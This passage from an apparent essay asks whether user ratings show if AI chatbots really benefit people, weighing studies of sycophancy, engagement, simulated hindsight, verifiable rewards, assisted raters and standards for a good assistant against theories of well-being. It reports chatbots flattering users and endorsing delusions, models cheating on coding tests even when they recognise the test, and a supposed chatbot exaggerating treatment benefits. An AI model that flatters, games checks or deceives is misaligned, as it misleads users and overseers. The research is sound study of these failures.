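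This figure appears to be in percentage points, though it is easy to misread as a relative increase. On general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time and the models' rate was 48 points higher. On posts to a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the human rate was zero by design and the models' was 51%. On statements describing harmful or dishonest actions, the models approved 47% of the time. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. These numbers couldn't produce a relative increase of 49%, because a relative increase from zero is undefined.

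The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, so the rates may not apply to current models. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it hasn't disappeared.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The table compares people who got the sycophantic version with people who got the non-sycophantic one.

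| Experiment | Participants | Felt they were in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, replies in a warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% more | 28% less |
| Imagined conflict, reply said to come from an AI or a person | 801 | 43% more | 21% less |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% more | 10% less |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where participants knew much more than they told the chatbot. Compared with the other version, the sycophantic version raised these participants' sense of being right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to apologise or make amends by about half a point. Every participant got a reply from the chatbot, so the experiments can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from the other version talking people out of their first opinion.

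Participants also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), an earlier version that covers the first and third experiments, put the difference in rated quality at 9% in both. But participants gave these answers straight after reading or chatting. The experiments didn't track whether the friendship suffered, whether participants came to regret not apologising, or whether they returned to the model. The results therefore show the signal before any correction, and leave open whether users would correct it later.

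Whether these people failed to get something they wanted, or were harmed in another way, depends on why they asked. A person who asks whether she treated her sister unfairly may want an honest outside opinion. If she gets flattery and takes it for honesty, she believes she got what she wanted but didn't, like the woman with the tax form. In the second experiment, the replies swayed people more if they thought the adviser was objective, which fits this reading. They may have believed they were getting an impartial view when they were not.

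Another user may ask about a disagreement with her sister because she wants to hear that she was right. The reply tells her so, and her thumbs-up accurately reports that she got what she wanted. Her sister may lose out, since she gets no apology and doesn't rate the reply. The user may also lose something else she wants, such as a good relationship with her sister, but that is separate from what she wanted from the reply.

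The experiments can't separate these cases. In the imagined conflicts, the reply could be compared with a verdict, but participants had no real want at stake. The live chats were about real conflicts, but the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones and nobody else judged who was at fault, so a participant who left feeling more in the right may have been correct. The study is good evidence that people like flattery and that it changes what they intend to do, but weaker evidence about how often it leaves them without what they wanted.

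Advice of this kind also resembles a credence good. A woman who doesn't apologise will probably never learn how her sister would have responded. In the earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider her point of view. A user who hears less about the other side, and is then less willing to get in touch, may have fewer chances to find out she was wrong.

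### Return visits as evidence

Companies can track who comes back instead of waiting for a second rating. Data on return visits cover every user and reflect whatever people have learned in the meantime. But people can return to something that does them little good, whether or not they realize it.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled this problem mathematically for platforms that show a stream of posts or videos. They treat the user as two decision-makers, one forward-looking and one impulsive. The forward-looking one decides whether to visit and would leave after seeing enough. But whenever the current item is tempting, the impulsive one continues to the next before the forward-looking one can choose to leave. The researchers count only the forward-looking one's preferences as what the user really wants.

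In the basic version of the model, a visit works out as follows:

average items per visit = *n* + *a* / (1 − *a*)

average net benefit per visit = *n*(*v* − *w*) − *w* × *a* / (1 − *a*)

Here *n* is the average number of items the user sees before she has had enough, *v* is the value to her of each of those items, and *w* is what she would have gained by doing something else. The chance that an item pulls her on to the next one is *a*. Items she sees after she has had enough are worth nothing to her but still use her time. The table sets *v* at 1.5 and *w* at 1.

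| Items before she has had enough (*n*) | Pull of each item (*a*) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit | Does she visit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 10 | 50% | 11 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 | 80% | 14 | 1 | Yes |
| 10 | 90% | 19 | −4 | No |
| 14 | 0% | 14 | 7 | Yes |

As the content becomes more tempting, she sees more items and benefits less. When the pull passes about 83%, a visit is no longer worthwhile and she quits altogether, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". Her departure corrects the signal, but without warning, because her engagement is highest just before she leaves. Until she leaves, a company that looks only at items per visit can't distinguish the third row from the last, although she benefits seven times as much in the last.

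The platform in this model aims to benefit its users, but it wrongly assumes that people want whatever they keep consuming. The researchers mention experiments in which people who gave up social media didn't seem less happy, and some seemed happier, which suggests that the problem isn't only theoretical.

But unlike the woman with the tax form, the user in the model knows what a visit is worth on average. Suppose she believes each item is worth 1.5 when it is really worth 0.8, perhaps because she reads health advice that is often wrong. With a pull of 50%, she expects to gain 4 from each visit but loses 3. She keeps coming back, and nothing in her behaviour reveals the loss. Departure corrects the signal when people who can't easily stop know that they are dissatisfied, but not when they are unaware that anything is wrong.

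False beliefs may even lead people to return to a chatbot. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which chatbots' endorsement of users' delusions was correlated with longer conversations. However, longer conversations give a chatbot more opportunities to endorse a delusion.

Real return rates are available for Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that finds scientific papers and writes reports with references. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyses its logs from February to August 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on fewer than 2% of reports, so the researchers looked at behaviour instead.

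| What happened | Share who returned |
|---|---|
| A new user's first query worked | 53% |
| A new user's first query ended in an error | 10% |
| An AI judge rated the report high in quality | 62.3% |
| An AI judge rated the report low in quality | 54.7% |

Receiving no report, an obvious failure, cut the return rate by 43 percentage points, while receiving a poor report was associated with a rate only 7.6 points lower. Some of this difference is expected, because the comparisons cover different groups of users and no report is worse than a bad one. But it is also consistent with users returning less often after failures they notice and mostly overlooking the rest.

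The smaller gap is hard to interpret. The AI judge presumably put some reports in the wrong group, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. The judge would also tend to miss the errors that matter most here, because a false statement that convinced both the reader and the judge would count towards high quality. Some topics may also produce better reports and attract researchers who would have returned anyway, which could make the difference look larger.

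Even if quality explained the whole gap, return visits would be a weak signal. Raising the share of good reports from 50% to 60% would raise the return rate by about 0.8 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a company would need roughly 66,000 reports each from the old version and the better one, a total of about half the 259,000 queries in the dataset. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily collect that many, but a small company might wait months to learn that its reports had improved.

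Users' other habits give the reply some support. About half of the people who used the report writer went back to an old report, typically hours later, and might have noticed something they had missed. Users also clicked on the evidence behind a claim 27% more often by their fourth query than on their first. Haddad and colleagues think users discover with experience that they can check claims this way. If so, detection rates may rise as people get used to a tool that makes checking easy. But these were mostly people doing research, who could open the cited passage in one click and knew the subject well enough to tell whether it supported the claim.

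## Other measures and what each assumes about well-being

A company that can't count on users to come back and correct their ratings can instead ask them after they know how things turned out, have a program check the result, give raters more information, or judge answers by a standard other than approval. Each of these methods catches failures that a thumbs-up misses, but each also misses some.

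### Ratings after the outcome

A traveller who rates a chatbot from the airport, with no ticket, will rate it accurately. The trouble is the delay, since a company can't wait two years for the tax office to write to its users before it trains the next model. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues replace the wait with a simulation. They used a shop much like the one in *Machine Bullshit*, and the training worked as follows:

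1. An AI model plays a shopper who needs a product with a certain feature, such as 8K resolution. The shopper consults the chatbots of two shops, which know the products' features.
2. The shopper decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A "world model", here the same AI model, simulates what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
4. Knowing the outcome, the shopper picks the shop that gave better service.
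5. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 of these choices.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on choices the shopper made without seeing any outcome. They then scored how well each decision served the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Any other purchase scored the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. In simulation, one model averaged −0.71 after training on these choices and 0.18 after training on hindsight.

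The researchers also tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people, each of whom shopped for an item with an assigned requirement. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
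|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have thought the chatbots were equally good. However, these people were shopping for televisions they didn't want, weren't risking their own money, and learned the truth within minutes. Those who bought nothing didn't find out anything further, so a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would have kept its rating.

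A simulated outcome can also be wrong. The researchers argue that this matters less than one might expect, provided the simulator doesn't see the conversation. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence by sounding confident. A simulator that never reads the conversation makes the same mistakes however confident the chatbot sounds, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating. When the researchers used a smaller, less accurate simulator, real utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

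But removing the reward for exaggeration doesn't by itself reward accuracy. If the simulator can't detect duplicate deductions and treats each tax form as 60% likely to be correct, it will give correct and faulty forms the same average score of 0.6. The shop avoided this problem because a table listed every product's features, but no such table exists for a user's tax affairs.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. The paper includes a bound on what a simulation of *N* steps can miss when it compares two chatbots, which one can write as a share of the largest possible difference between them:

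share missed ≤ γ^(*N* + 1)

Here γ, which is below 1, is the weight of each step relative to the one before. If a step is a month and γ is 0.95, a one-year simulation could miss up to 51% of the largest possible difference, and a three-year simulation up to 15%. Only the three-year simulation would include a penalty notice that arrives after two years.

Even accurate hindsight may be incomplete. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot tells her that only the $950 model does, and she buys it. If she later learns only that the racks adjust, she will stay satisfied without knowing that she overpaid by $180.

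### Programs that check the result

Some developers leave out the rater and use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and the model receives a reward if the answer passes. For a maths problem, the program might compare the answer with a known solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that for a coding task, the model receives a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, and is rewarded if its changes pass a set of hidden tests.

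Checking whether the work is correct fits the plain desire-fulfilment theory most closely, because the score doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A confident explanation doesn't help a program pass its tests, and a correct tax form would get full marks even if its owner distrusted it.

But the model is rewarded for passing a check that somebody has to write. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses the term "accepted errors" for answers that pass the check but fail the intended task. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct and another 10% are accepted errors, so it earns a reward 70% of the time. If training changes these figures to 50% and 30%, it earns a reward 80% of the time but gives fewer correct answers. Tests that miss failures have the same effect here as a low detection rate among users.

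Models do exploit such gaps. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks altered so that models can pass the tests only by cheating. Frontier models cheated often, and stronger models generally cheated more. *Coding or Cheating?* reports that models differ in how often and how far they exploit a task, and that some do so even while recognising that they are in a test environment.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares tests that a coding agent can see, which check features one at a time, with hidden tests that combine the same features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code. It was also larger for smaller models, which seems to conflict with *ImpossibleBench*. This may be because the two benchmarks measure different things. An agent that honestly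 tries to build the whole program may still fail to make its parts work together, and *SpecBench* would count that as reward hacking.

Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour comes from training on the checks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one account in which models bring the habit from earlier training, and another in which training on a faulty check amplifies it. Its experiments suggest that the answer depends on the fault. Models exploited a shortcut more when it worked on more of the prompts, although the size of the training steps affected whether exploitation rose or fell overall.

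Lenient checks seem particularly risky. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used tasks with written rules that a program could apply exactly, then damaged the checking program in seven ways. In every repeat, training with one over-lenient version gave worse true results than training with the exact check, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. A second lenient version did more harm. This suggests that, for a tax chatbot, a check that passes doubtful forms may be worse than its average accuracy implies.

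A check can also be too strict. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the user asked the agent to stop before sending a job offer, and the program failed the agent for doing so. Many requests also produce nothing a program can check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work on a "reliability cliff", a sharp fall in agreement with the truth once the reward can no longer be checked mechanically. For example, a program can't check whether a bedtime story delighted a child, and her parent's thumbs-up is much better evidence.

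### Raters who know more

A company can also keep the rater but inform her better, by giving her more time, showing her evidence, or having an expert or another AI model criticise the answer first. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of help at Google DeepMind. Hired raters judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the researchers compared these judgments with those of more careful raters.

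An AI fact-checker got 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences right, while individual raters got 75.1%. But people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. The researchers therefore gave new groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on those sentences. The table shows how often raters were right when the AI's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What raters saw from the AI | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
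|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

Showing raters only the evidence raised their overall accuracy on these sentences from a reported 69.3% to 73.3%. Judging by the first row, the unassisted figure was nearer 67%, so the gain may have been larger. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made them more likely to accept its mistakes. The best arrangement, which got 91.3% of all the sentences right, used the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise took a majority vote of people who had seen the evidence.

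Accuracy reflects both how often raters detect false sentences and how often they wrongly doubt true ones, so it differs from the detection rate. If half of the sentences were true, the gap between how often raters doubt false sentences and how often they doubt true ones would be twice the accuracy minus 1. A rise in accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3% would then widen that gap from 0.39 to 0.47, which would strengthen the reward for real improvement by about a fifth.

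When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment after the raters had practised, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped with the difficult sentences. Showing raters the AI's full output, including its confidence, now made them less accurate. Perhaps practised raters were already finding the same evidence themselves. A company using this kind of assistance would have to keep testing whether it still improves raters' accuracy.

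Results from a legal task were also encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant helped people check whether cases met the legal requirements for a default judgment, a ruling for the person who sued that a court may issue when the other side doesn't respond. Their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and they took about 26% less time.

But raters may notice an error and still not change their ratings. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. Yet they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with planted errors, compared with 17% of cases without them. A reward model trained on those ratings would have received little information about the errors the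 experts had noticed.

When the user is the rater, better information brings believed fulfilment closer to desire fulfilment. This fits both an awareness requirement and Sumner's view that satisfaction must be informed. A better-informed hired rater can give better evidence about the user's form.

### Standards other than approval

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want chatbots to follow the norms of a good assistant. This would change what chatbots aim for as well as the evidence used to judge them. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a user wants. It helps her make hard choices well but leaves the decisions to her, and it considers her deeper values and other people's interests as well as her latest request.

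They think developers already train chatbots to meet such norms, though developers don't describe it that way. Hired raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so their ratings are evidence about whether it meets a standard. If raters apply the standard badly, a developer can reject their ratings without denying that they sincerely preferred the answers they chose.

The paper also considers the smaller change of aiming at what a user would prefer if she knew more. This is enough for the woman with the tax form, who lacks only information. It is less useful when people's values change, since someone may take up a new way of life without becoming better informed.

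Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, agree that preferences are the wrong target but object to the proposal that the people affected should negotiate the standards. They argue that the negotiation may endorse bad values if the participants hold them. They want a fixed minimum instead, under which AI systems should aim at competence within limits set by accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. For example, they would have developers judge a business plan by whether the business survives, because flattery can't change that outcome the way it can sway a rater.

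The dispute makes little difference to tax forms, since hardly anyone would want wrong sums. It matters more for advice about a quarrel with a sister, where people disagree about what good advice is. Kazeev and Phan accept that someone has to choose which outcomes to measure. They say that the user's goal should determine this choice, and that where people legitimately disagree about the goal, the choice is a value judgement. Their proposal is a position paper without experiments, and research on coding agents suggests that outcome measures need safeguards too, since a model can exploit a test suite even though it can't flatter one.

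Kazeev and Phan also identify a danger in rewarding outcomes alone. If patients who overestimate a treatment's benefits are more likely to keep taking it, a chatbot rewarded for their health may learn to exaggerate those benefits. It would then be deceiving patients for their own good, rather than to win their approval as a sycophantic chatbot does. They therefore require honesty no matter how much good a deception would do.

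Both proposals are standards for how assistants should treat people, not theories of well-being, so one can accept either while believing that well-being consists in pleasure, fulfilled desires or something else. A company that scored its chatbot on users' health, whether or not users cared about it, would come closer to an objective-list theory, on which certain things benefit people even if they don't want them.

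### Overruling a satisfied user

Under any of these measures, an answer can count as a failure even if the user was happy with it. She might reasonably question whether the company should be judging that. People usually object to paternalism because it interferes with a person's choices for her own good, and here the company seems to claim that it knows better than she does whether it served her.

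Part of the reply to this complaint is that ignoring a thumbs-up during training takes nothing away from the person who gave it, since she already has her answer. But the complaint has some merit, because the next model will behave differently and people who liked the old model's agreeable manner will lose it.

Correcting a user's information is different from replacing her aims. If a company shows the woman that she entered a deduction twice, she still judges the form by her own standards and is free to decide that she doesn't care. If the company marks down a quick, correct answer because it thinks she ought to learn tax law, it replaces her aim with its own. *SIGMA* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a principle for AI models, which says that people benefit from "a genuinely useful result, not the appearance of one", and that a model should make the risks of a request clear and then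 respect the person's choice.

Someone who accepts subjective desire satisfaction could answer that correcting her information makes her worse off if nobody would ever have discovered the error. That may be so, but she asked the company to check her form. If it kept the error from her because she was happier not knowing, it would be overriding her request for her own good, which is the paternalism the objection was supposed to prevent.

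People don't always want information, though, so a chatbot can't assume that more of it always serves them. The woman who asked whether her dog had suffered may have wanted comfort, and if so, an unrequested account of the dog's last hours wouldn't give her that. A chatbot could ask what she would like to know, or tell her something both true and kind.

The distinction does not easily settle cases where a person knows the facts and wants something harmful, like the simulated therapy users who wanted encouragement to take drugs. Refusing them goes against a present aim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow a person's values to take priority over an immediate request, which is easier to defend if the user has said she wants to stay sober than if the company has only assumed it. Laukkonen and colleagues ask who has the standing to define human flourishing, and leave the question open.

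A chatbot can also change people's aims, which makes their later approval harder to interpret. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that a system can satisfy the preferences people express whether it respects their agency or has shaped what they want. If a chatbot has talked someone out of caring about accuracy, she could learn about the duplicate deduction and still give a thumbs-up. Her hindsight rating would be fully informed, but on Sumner's view it might not be autonomous.

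### The tax form under each measure

The table applies each measure to the reply that wrongly approved the form.

| Measure | How it could catch the error | How it could miss the error | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight rating | The tax office writes to her and she changes her rating | She never hears about it | Desire fulfilment with an awareness requirement |
| Simulated hindsight | The simulator predicts a penalty and she rates the reply with that in mind | The simulator overlooks the duplicate or stops too early | The same, as far as the simulation is accurate |
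| Automatic check | A program looks for repeated entries | The two entries have slightly different descriptions | Plain desire fulfilment, if the check matches what she wants |
| Better-informed user | She sees the two entries side by side before rating | She overlooks them, or notices but doesn't change her rating | Desire fulfilment with an awareness requirement |
| Better-informed hired rater | An accountant compares the form with her receipts | The accountant has the form but not the receipts | None, since it records a third party's verdict |
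| Standard for a good assistant | The standard forbids approving a form without checking it | Nobody can tell whether the chatbot checked | None, since it concerns conduct |

An automatic check and the user's own knowledge work well together here. A program can instantly compare every entry on the form, which she is unlikely to do, and the chatbot can show her the two matching deductions before she files. She can then say whether she copied one donation twice or gave the same amount to the same charity on two occasions, which the program can't determine. If she gave twice, the form was correct, and a check that rejected every repeated entry would have trained the chatbot to remove a deduction she was entitled to.
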